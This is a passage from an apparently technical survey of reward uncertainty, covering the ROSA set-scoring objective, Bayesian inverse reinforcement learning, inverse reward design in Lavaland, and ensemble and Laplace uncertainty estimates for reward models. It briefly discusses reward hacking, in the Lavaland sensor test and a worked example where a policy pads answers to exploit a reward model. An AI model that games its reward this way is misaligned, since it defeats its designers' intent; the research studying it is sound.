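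Even an agent that can't ask may have reason to wait. Suppose the chatbot can commit to C now, or earn nothing for one step and then choose between B and C. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a probability $p$ of learning B's true reward during that step, waiting is worth $0.9(0.2 + 0.4p)$, which exceeds the 0.2 from choosing C now if $p$ is above about 6%. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) proves a general version of this result for an agent with a fixed chance, at each step, of learning the true reward. Until it learns the reward, the agent's best policy balances average reward against keeping its options open, and the chance of learning determines how much weight each gets.

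Letting someone else choose can be worth as much as asking. If the user knows whether B suits them and chooses well, letting them choose between B and C is also worth 0.6.

### Scoring several answers together

The remaining condition is that the agent maximises expected return. An agent that avoids risk breaks it, and so does one whose developers score it on several answers at once. GX-Chen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and New York University, take the second route with an objective called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). This is the method, described earlier, of counting only the best of several answers under each randomly drawn reward function. For $n$ independent answers and a distribution $\rho$ over reward functions, the main version of the objective is

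$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{i} R(Y_i)\Big]$$

Take the user who asks how to get to Cambridge, and suppose there is a 60% chance that they mean the city in England, 30% Massachusetts and 10% Ontario. Each of the three reward functions gives 1 to directions for its own Cambridge and 0 to anything else. If function $i$ has probability $\alpha_i$ and the policy gives the matching answer with probability $p_i$, the objective becomes

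$$J(\pi) = \sum_i \alpha_i\big(1 - (1-p_i)^n\big)$$

With $n = 1$ this is $\sum_i \alpha_i p_i$, which is linear, and the best policy always answers "England". With two or more answers, extra probability on England has diminishing returns, because it increasingly produces duplicates. Raising $p_i$ slightly improves the objective at a rate of $n\alpha_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, and at the optimum this rate is equal for every answer that the policy uses. Let $b_i$ stand for $\alpha_i$ raised to the power $-1/(n-1)$, which is larger for less probable reward functions. Solving for the probabilities then gives

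$$p_i = 1 - (k-1)\,\frac{b_i}{b_1 + b_2 + \dots + b_k}$$

where the reward functions run from most to least probable and $k$ is the largest number for which $p_k$ is positive. For $n = 2$, the three values of $b_i$ are 1.67, 3.33 and 10. With $k = 3$ the formula gives Ontario a negative probability, so $k$ must be 2. England then gets $1 - 1.67/5$, or 67%, and Massachusetts 33%.

| Answers per set | England | Massachusetts | Ontario | Chance that a single answer is right | Chance that at least one in the set is right |
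|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 43% | 86% |

The mixed policy depends on both having several reward functions and scoring answers in sets. With one reward function, repeating its best answer is optimal. With several reward functions, if each set is scored by its mean instead of its maximum, the objective reduces to ordinary expected reward. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that no formula that scores one answer at a time can require a mixed policy, however it combines the rewards. The policy's score would still be an average over its answers, so always giving the highest-scoring answer would do at least as well.

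During training, an answer gets credit under a given reward function only if it scores higher than every other answer in its set. The credit is its margin over the runner-up. Two correct answers in the same set get nothing, because removing either one wouldn't lower the set's score. This pushes the policy towards answers that the rest of the set lacks. It also slows learning if the sets are much larger than the number of reward functions, since most sets then contain duplicates. A smoother version, ROSA+Softmax, gives better answers more weight but doesn't ignore the others.

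Taking the maximum assumes that a user comparing drafts, or a program that checks solutions, can tell which answer is best. If the chatbot shows B and C together and the user keeps the better one, the pair is worth 0.6, the same as asking first. Scoring sets of answers therefore lets the agent benefit from information that arrives after it has acted. Drawing the answers independently is inefficient, because a chatbot that listed directions to all three Cambridges would be right every time. GX-Chen and colleagues discuss a concurrent method by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues that generates the answers one after another, so that later ones can depend on earlier ones.

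### Conflicting preferences and unreliable judges

GX-Chen and colleagues first tested ROSA on a small neural network that writes sequences of integers. One reward function gives +1 if every integer has the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, −1 if every integer has the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The second function reverses the signs. The two rewards average to 0 for every sequence, so ordinary training taught the network nothing. Multiplying the reward by a diversity bonus didn't help, because the rewards still cancelled out. With ROSA, the network learned to write both kinds of sequence. A single answer satisfied a given reward function about half the time, and larger samples included both kinds.

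All policies here have the same expected reward, so ordinary training had no better policy to find. For a user who sees one sequence, the ROSA policy is an even bet, like reply A. It does better only when the user sees several sequences and picks one.

In a second test, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, on competition mathematics with four reward functions. Each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced answers mostly between 400 and 1,600 characters long. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall as ordinary training did.

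The third test had eight judges for each mathematics problem, of whom 6, 3 or 1 had the correct answer. The model wasn't told which judges were correct. Each judge gave a reward of 1 to an answer that matched its own and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried ordinary training on the average score and two pessimistic rules, one that takes the lowest of the eight scores and one that subtracts their standard deviation from their mean. ROSA was the most robust to the wrong judges. A model trained with ROSA was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts on AIME 2025, a harder competition.

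The pessimistic rules were badly suited to this test. One uses the lowest score, so if even one judge is wrong, a correct answer gets 0, the same as nonsense. The other subtracts the standard deviation from the mean. It works with six correct judges, when a correct answer scores 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32. With three, a correct answer scores 0.38 − 0.48 = −0.11, so a model that follows this rule does better by giving an answer that no judge accepts, which scores 0. Pessimism makes more sense when reward models agree about good answers and disagree about strange ones, and this result provides little evidence about that case.

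ROSA's advantage over ordinary training is harder to explain. With six correct judges, the correct answer has the highest average reward, so the ideal policy for ordinary training always gives it. If the two wrong judges have different answers and each set contains eight attempts, the formula above shows that ROSA's ideal policy gives the correct answer only 44% of the time. The measured advantage must come from how training proceeds or generalises, not from a better optimum. ROSA may do better because it gives more credit to rare successes on hard problems.

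### When only one answer is used

If a user sees a single answer that nobody selected from a larger set, ROSA's mixed policy can't have a higher expected reward than always giving the answer with the highest mean reward, because its expected reward is a weighted average of the answers' mean rewards. In the Cambridge example, the chance of being right falls from 60% to 50% for a policy trained on sets of two, and to 43% for one trained on sets of four. Mixing lowers the expected reward unless the answers have equal mean rewards, as correct solutions of different lengths did.

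Variety may still be useful. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that still gives several kinds of answer will be easier to adapt to individual users later. That benefit depends on future learning, which the second of the four conditions excludes.

Variety also spreads risk when the same uncertainty affects many users. If every user gets B, it succeeds for all of them or fails for all of them. If half get B and the other half get a reply that succeeds exactly when B fails, the average reward is certain to be 0. The expected reward is 0 in both cases, so the second arrangement is better only for a developer who wants to avoid risk.

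## Inferring a distribution over reward functions from human behaviour

The examples so far have assumed the agent's probabilities for different reward functions. One way to obtain them is to infer what people might want from what they do. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the Bayesian version, which produces a posterior distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess.

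A single estimate of the reward function would hide much of the uncertainty about it. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well even after unlimited demonstrations, and that in practice demonstrations are few.

### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Suppose a robot watches a person arrive at the same junction every morning. Left leads to a café one step away, and right leads to a library two steps away. The robot considers two possible reward functions for the person and initially gives each probability 1/2. Under "coffee", reaching the café gives a reward of 1 and reaching the library gives 0. Under "books", these rewards are swapped.

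The robot first calculates the optimal Q-value of each turn under each candidate. This value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, turning left is worth 0.9 under "coffee" and 0 under "books". Turning right is worth 0 under "coffee" and 0.81 under "books", because the library is further away.

It then needs a model of how people choose. The standard one, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that better actions are more likely but not certain:

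$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and is not the weight of the KL penalty. At $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. With two actions and $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with Q-values in place of rewards.

If $\beta = 2$, a person who wants coffee turns left with probability 0.86, and a person who wants books turns left with probability 0.17. One left turn therefore raises the probability that the person wants coffee from 0.5 to 0.84, and a second raises it to 0.96.

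A third candidate shows why the posterior may stay wide. Someone who doesn't care about coffee but dislikes the library (a reward of −1) would turn left with probability 0.83, almost as often as a coffee lover. Observing many more mornings at this junction would barely separate the two, though the difference matters to a robot deciding whether to bring the person a coffee.

If there are only a few candidate reward functions, the robot can compute each one's posterior probability directly. Usually there are infinitely many, so Ramachandran and Amir drew samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm starts from some reward function and proposes a small random change to it. For both the old and new functions, it multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the demonstrations given that function. It moves to the new function if the new product is higher, and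 otherwise moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. Over many steps, the fraction of time it spends in each region of reward functions is about equal to that region's posterior probability.

Each proposal needs new Q-values, so the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again at every step. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) notes that solving it once for a complex visual task can take hours or days. The paper's method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, avoids planning by using ranked demonstrations. The sampler adds up the rewards that a candidate gives to each demonstration and uses the Bradley-Terry model to check how well the totals fit the ranking. The researchers also train a neural network in advance, freeze everything except its last layer, and sample only that layer's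 weights. The reward is then a weighted sum of fixed features, so the sampler can compute each demonstration's feature totals once and reuse them.

It drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop, and agents trained on the results learned to play Atari games without seeing the score. It is this fast because the posterior covers only the last layer. If the frozen features leave out something that people care about, the samples can't reflect it.

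Bajgar and colleagues cut the cost in another way. Their method, QVIRL, learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the rewards from it:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big]$$

Computing rewards from Q-values takes one calculation, while the reverse requires solving the task. QVIRL also replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution (here a Gaussian) to the posterior.

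The researchers tested QVIRL on 100 random grids with five short demonstrations each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a state 90% of the time. The figure for AVRIL, an earlier variational method, was 52%, because AVRIL keeps a single estimate of the Q-values and so ignores much of the uncertainty. When the algorithms could choose where the next demonstration started, QVIRL learned nearly as fast as a slow but accurate sampler, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. The demonstrators were simulated and followed the Boltzmann model, so these results show good calibration only when the model of the human is right.

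QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. On two Atari games it scored slightly below IQ-Learn, a strong method (19.7 against 20.0 on Pong, and 701 against 740 on Space Invaders), but it has the advantage of learning a posterior, whereas IQ-Learn learns a single estimate.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) adapts the same formula to reward models that score each step of a language model's reasoning. Averaging over every possible reward function is intractable, so the method takes a weighted average over an ensemble in which each member represents one hypothesis.

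### A written reward as evidence

Designers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating a task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot should treat this function as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the earlier lava example, the designer gave lava no penalty, but she tested the robot only in places without lava, where a heavy penalty would have produced the same behaviour. Her reward function is therefore no evidence that she considers lava harmless.

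The robot interprets the designer's reward much as people interpret speech. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, the robot compares the reward the designer wrote with others she could have written.

In the formal version, each path has a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot \phi$. The true weights are $w^*$, and the designer writes proxy weights $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the robot's behaviour in the training environment when it follows $\tilde w$. The observation model assumes that the designer tends to write proxies that lead to truly good behaviour in that environment:

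$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_v)\,dv$$

where $v$ ranges over all the proxies that the designer could have written, and $\phi_v$ stands for the features of the behaviour that each would have produced.

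As a small example, suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one on dirt and one across two cells of grass. The designer can write either "avoid grass" or "seek grass", and the robot follows either exactly. She writes "avoid grass". With $\beta = 1$ and three equally likely candidates for the true reward, the result is:

| Candidate reward per cell | Chance that she writes "avoid grass" | Posterior probability |
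|---|---|---|
| Grass −1, lava 0 | 88% | 47% |
| Grass −1, lava −10 | 88% | 47% |
| Grass +1, lava 0 | 12% | 6% |

The robot has learned a good deal about grass and nothing about lava.

The normalising constant $Z(w)$ stops the robot from favouring reward functions just because they assign high reward to every outcome. A candidate that added 5 points to both routes would multiply the numerator by $e^5$, or about 148, although the designer's choice is no evidence for that candidate. $Z(w)$ grows by the same factor, so the effect cancels.

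In the example, $Z(w)$ has two terms, but a realistic problem has infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot must solve a planning problem for each one. Markov chain Monte Carlo doesn't remove this difficulty, because it only cancels constants that are the same for every candidate, and $Z(w)$ is different for each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first draws a limited number of proxies at random, plans for each one, and sums over those. The second replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over paths $\xi$:

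$$Z(w) \approx \left(\int \exp\big(w\cdot\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This second version amounts to inverse reinforcement learning from imaginary data. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations. The better the designer is at writing rewards, the larger $\beta$ is.

### Lavaland

The researchers tested the idea in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot moves towards a target. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared how often the path touched lava for robots that inferred a posterior over reward functions and for a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward.

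In two versions of the test, the robot had features that directly indicated the terrain. In one, the lava indicator had never been active in training, so the proxy's weight on it was arbitrary. The other imitated reward hacking, using two sensors that gave matching readings for every cell in training. On the test maps, the first sensor registered lava as grass and the second registered it as the target. A robot that takes the proxy literally might head for the lava. Rewards based on either sensor fit the proxy equally well, so a robot that infers a posterior over reward functions prefers a target that both sensors register as the target.

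The other two versions were harder because nothing indicated lava. Each terrain instead produced its own pattern of 50 noisy measurements. The designer wanted a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fitted a linear function from the raw measurements to these rewards, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise the three terrains and assigned the rewards to its outputs.

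The robots that inferred a distribution over reward functions planned for the worst case by taking the lowest sampled reward separately at each step. This was more reliable than taking the lowest total for the whole path, because a sample had to give a low reward to only one terrain, not to all of them at once. Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome is assigned a reward of zero.

These robots touched lava much less often than the literal one in both versions with indicators, and also when the proxy used raw measurements. All the robots did considerably worse with the classifier. It labels every cell as dirt, grass or target, so there is a fair chance that it will label at least one lava cell as a target worth 1. Inference is also harder, because the robot has to connect behaviour on terrain that the classifier has already sorted to a reward on the raw measurements. It must find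 a linear function of the measurements that reproduces the behaviour, and work out how uncertain it is about that function, although the classifier's output is not linear in the measurements.

Lavaland measures only how well a robot avoids one unfamiliar hazard, so a robot that avoided everything new would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one, because the worst sampled reward for an unfamiliar object is low whether the object is valuable or dangerous. They expected the solution to be asking the designer.

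### Asking the designer

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned this suggestion into a method. In its example, Alice is writing a reward function for a program that buys plane tickets. She likes low prices, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She first penalises only price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stopover. After she adds a penalty for stopovers, it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. But she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights, and the program buys one the next time.

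Inverse reward design would learn from this only that the $7 flight was the best one available. The active version asks Alice to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither, but choosing the $8 flight shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Comparing bad options can provide far more information than naming the best one. If there are ten possible proxies and Alice never makes a mistake, naming the best has ten possible results, while comparing them in pairs can reveal any of 3.6 million complete rankings.

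The program picks the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with the true reward. This mutual information is the epistemic part of uncertainty about a label, as defined earlier. A question scores well if the program can't predict the answer but Alice would be sure of it, so questions she would answer almost at random score badly.

In simulations, as few as five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions on new problems than full inverse reward design. Questions chosen to be informative did better still. A second kind of question, which asks the designer to set one weight while the others stay fixed, also worked well. The answers came from the same model that the program used to interpret them, so the experiments don't show how accurately real designers would answer.

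The designer's answers still concern only one training environment. If that environment has no lava, no answer can depend on lava, and Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their program can't learn its weight. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, therefore asks about the environments the robot meets after deployment. The robot collects these into batches, and the designer answers each question separately for every environment in the batch. The posterior after one batch becomes the prior for the next, and the robot plans cautiously in the meantime. In simulated grids, the robot adapted quickly when new features appeared. However, the designer has to answer more questions, and the robot has to survive its first encounter with each new feature without any information about that feature's value.

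### Separating preferences from mistakes

All these methods depend on a model of the human. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones. Suppose the person at the junction would rather study in the library but turns left to the café out of habit. After ten left turns, the robot puts the odds of "coffee" against "books" at about 14 million to one. Random mistakes average out over many observations, but a habit makes the robot more and more certain of the wrong answer. That certainty can lead it to overrule people when it shouldn't.

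Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone isn't enough to infer a person's biases together with their preferences. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. The person's policy is then $\pi = p(R)$.

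Even if the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every reward function is still possible, because for each one some planner turns it into that policy. The person at the junction may want coffee and choose well, or hate coffee and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing and turn left by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere, so the robot can't tell them apart by observing more. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

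When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Their argument that this doesn't help has three parts:

- Any such description must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy itself. "This person has no preferences and follows this policy" adds almost nothing to the policy, and is therefore among the simplest.
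- Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, produces the same policy with a program of about the same length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.
- The description that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the simplest ones, because it must also record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable description would have to specify how strong this bias is for chocolate and how strong for wine.

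The last part is a conjecture, and critics object that human behaviour is itself complicated, so the shortest program that generates it might still be a complicated one containing real preferences and biases. They add that a similar argument would apply to physics, where a list of every event in history is an alternative to a set of laws, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor fails there.

This objection doesn't affect the reversed reward. Any advantage that simplicity gives to $R$ over $-R$ amounts to a few symbols and depends on the programming language. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why the comparison with physics fails here. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability, but either can be used to make predictions. The choice between $R$ and $-R$ matters because a robot that maximises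 $-R$ does the opposite of what the person wants.

A better reply is that the robot can start with more assumptions. If it assumes that people get what they want more often than they would by chance, it can rule out the reversed reward. If it also assumes that people have preferences, it can rule out the reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hope that minimal assumptions like these, together with enough data, will resolve the remaining ambiguity. They call such assumptions normative because observation can't supply them, and infer that people share many of them because people often agree about what others want and where others go wrong.

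Boltzmann rationality is a strong assumption of this sort, but weaker ones are available. Evans and colleagues, whose work Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, specified possible biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with the preferences. That approach would help with the person at the junction only if habit were one of the specified biases.

### When no candidate fits

The true reward may also be missing from the list of candidates, in which case the posterior can be both narrow and wrong. Mindermann and colleagues showed this with a true reward that depended on combinations of features, when their program's candidates were only simple weighted sums. The posterior ended up with low entropy, but the program still made poor decisions in new environments. When the candidates also included combinations, the same simple questions were enough for the program to do well.

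In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues try to detect the problem by inferring $\beta$ along with the reward. The posterior puts more weight on high values of $\beta$ if some candidate reward explains the person's actions well, and on low values if none does, because the person then appears to act at random.

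Suppose the person at the junction goes to the café on wet days and the library on dry ones, and the robot has no concept of weather. After five turns each way, a robot with $\beta$ fixed at 2 gives "books" a probability of 65% and "coffee" 35%, although neither is right. If the robot instead starts with even odds on $\beta = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, the probability of $\beta = 0$ rises to 96%, and the two rewards stay almost equally likely. The robot can't tell whether the person is careless or has a reason missing from the robot's model, but in both cases it should not draw conclusions about the reward. It might stop and ask, or ignore what it has seen and keep to its earlier plan.

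Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate reward functions covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right candidate. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which no candidate covered, the posterior was spread over all the candidates with a low $\beta$.

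They also tested corrections, in which a person pushes the arm while it is moving. Here the robot estimates $\beta$ by comparing the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the modelled features by the same amount. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to bring the cup closer to the table, so the robot learns from it. Someone who twists the cup upright may lower it slightly by accident, but a much gentler push would have lowered it just as far, so the robot mostly ignores the change in height.

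In a study with 12 participants, this robot ended up closer to the intended behaviour than one with a fixed $\beta$ when people corrected something outside its list of candidates. There was no significant difference when they corrected something on the list. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task, which makes sense, because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

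$\beta$ can be low even when the robot's candidates include the right one. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's measure drops to the table immediately. A single natural demonstration therefore looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the right candidate clearly.

The robot makes a more dangerous error when a wrong candidate fits the behaviour well. When people started from a different position, some of the paths that kept the cup away from their bodies also kept it away from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The habitual café visitor would fool it in the same way, because "coffee" explains every left turn. A longer list of candidates is less likely to omit the true reward, but more likely to include a wrong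 candidate that explains any particular demonstration. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with a long list would need much more, and more varied, human input to tell that none of its candidates was right.

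## Reward models that estimate their own ignorance

A reward model built on a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and each setting of them defines a candidate reward function. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over these settings, so researchers approximate it with either a handful of trained models or a simple distribution over a small part of one model. They treat the spread of the resulting rewards as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

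### Ensembles of whole models

The most common method is to train $K$ reward models that differ in something random and score each reply with all of them. The estimated reward is their mean, and the estimated uncertainty is their standard deviation:

$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K r_k(x,y),\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^K\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

In the first example, a single reward model scored the strange response C at 10. If four other models gave it 2, 1, 0 and −3, the mean would be 2 and the uncertainty 4.8, a clear warning. Lou and colleagues instead measure uncertainty as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which here is 13.

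The members of an ensemble can disagree because many parameter settings fit the training comparisons about equally well but score unfamiliar replies differently. Training needs some randomness to lead the members to different settings. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every member from the same pretrained language model but gave each a random final layer. They also gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, chosen at random for each member, so each member learned from a different half of the data. They then trained all the layers. An ensemble of five such models needs about five times the training, memory and computation of one.

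### Why the members have to be centred

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so each member can add any constant to its scores for a given prompt without changing its predictions. Suppose one member gives replies A and B scores of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both predict that 73% of people will prefer A, so they agree on everything a comparison could test, yet the formula above gives each reply an uncertainty of 7.1. Taking the lower of the two scores would not help, because it would always come from the first member.

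Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for each comparison between a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't affect the predicted preference, so training can reduce this penalty to zero without making the predictions worse. Both members then give A 0.5 and B −0.5, and the false disagreement disappears. *RewardUQ* uses the same term and warns that practitioners often overlook it. The penalty acts only on training prompts, so the members' constants may still differ on unfamiliar ones. The spread of the difference $r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)$ is a safer measure for choosing between two replies, because the constants cancel.

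### Small heads and adapters

An ensemble needs less computation if its members share one language model. The model turns the prompt and reply into an embedding $z$, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and its parameters stay frozen. Developers then train several small networks, called heads, to turn $z$ into a reward. Running the language model takes most of the computation, and it happens only once per reply. The mean and uncertainty follow the same formulas as before, and the spread comes from the heads' random starting points. As with the frozen features of Brown and colleagues, no head can recover what the embedding omits, so all the heads may give similar but wrong rewards.

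Low-rank adapters are a compromise between giving each ensemble member its own language model and giving it only its own head. For each large weight matrix $W$ in the shared language model, an adapter learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. Each member has its own adapters and head, so members can develop different features as well as weight the same features differently. The adapters take little storage, but scoring a reply with eight members means running the language model eight times.

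### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and scores the same reply several times, each time with a different set of units switched off (a "mask"). The scores go into the ensemble formulas as if each mask were a separate model, but only one model has to be trained.

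The version in *RewardUQ* has no reward head at all. As the first section explained, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. A language model trained on comparisons through this formula, a method known as direct preference optimisation, therefore contains an implicit reward model. The last term is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. The masks act just before the model's output layer, so most of the computation for a reply can be shared between them.

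Researchers disagree about whether dropout approximates a posterior well. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites several studies that found the approximation poor, and a small example below shows one way it can go wrong.

### A Bayesian linear head

The last method trains a single head whose reward is a weighted sum of the embedding, $r=\theta^\top z$, and puts a probability distribution on the weights $\theta$. The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $1/\lambda$ for each weight. Training finds the most probable weights, $\hat\theta$. The Laplace approximation then treats the posterior as a Gaussian centred on $\hat\theta$, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away from its peak. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, measures this curvature:

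$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i w_i\,\Delta z_i\,\Delta z_i^\top,\qquad w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

Here $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the choice. The reward and its uncertainty are

$$r(x,y)=\hat\theta^\top z,\qquad u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

The method needs no ensemble and can be added to a reward model that has already been trained. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applies it only to the final layer, because the number of entries in $H$ is the square of the number of weights, and computing them takes a pass over all the training data. The final layer had about 512 weights, which gives about 262,000 entries. Applying the method to all the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters would require 64 billion billion. Because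 of this restriction, the paper represents uncertainty about only 512 or so of the roughly 6 million parameters it trained.

Some methods cover more of the network. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes Laplace-LoRA, which applies the same approximation to low-rank adapters. Zhou and Biyik restrict the whole network's parameters to 200 directions and update a Gaussian over those directions after each comparison. On simulated robot and maze tasks, their method was about five times faster than an ensemble of five and had the lowest calibration error of the five methods they tried. Their networks had two layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

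### A worked example

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, accuracy and length, and $\lambda=1$. In all 100 training comparisons, one reply is accurate and long, (1, 1), and the other is inaccurate and short, (0, 0), so each $\Delta z$ is (1, 1). People choose the accurate, long reply in 73 of the comparisons.

Accuracy and length always occur together in this data, so the most probable weights are equal, at 0.485 each. The predicted probability of choosing the first reply is $\sigma(0.97)$, or 0.725, so each $w_i$ is 0.199. This gives

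$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+19.9\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}20.9&19.9\\19.9&20.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0.512&-0.488\\-0.488&0.512\end{pmatrix}$$

For the accurate long reply, $z^\top H^{-1}z$ is $0.512+0.512-2\times0.488=0.048$, and its square root is 0.22. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Reply | Embedding | Estimated reward | Uncertainty before any data | Uncertainty after 100 comparisons |
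|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | (1, 1) | 0.97 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Accurate and short | (1, 0) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Inaccurate and long | (0, 1) | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Inaccurate and very long | (0, 3) | 1.46 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

The head has learned the sum of the two weights well but nothing about their difference. The inaccurate, very long reply gets the highest estimated reward, so a policy might learn to pad its answers, but that reply also has by far the highest uncertainty. Uncertainty grows in proportion to length because no comparison varied length alone.

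The estimated difference between the accurate short reply and the inaccurate long one is 0, with an uncertainty of 1.41, the same as before any data. If the person compared these two replies once and chose the accurate one, the estimated difference would rise to 0.67 and its uncertainty would fall to 1.18. Another comparison of the kind already collected would change neither number. This is Young's distinction, from an earlier section, between ignorance that more of the same data can reduce and ignorance that needs different data.

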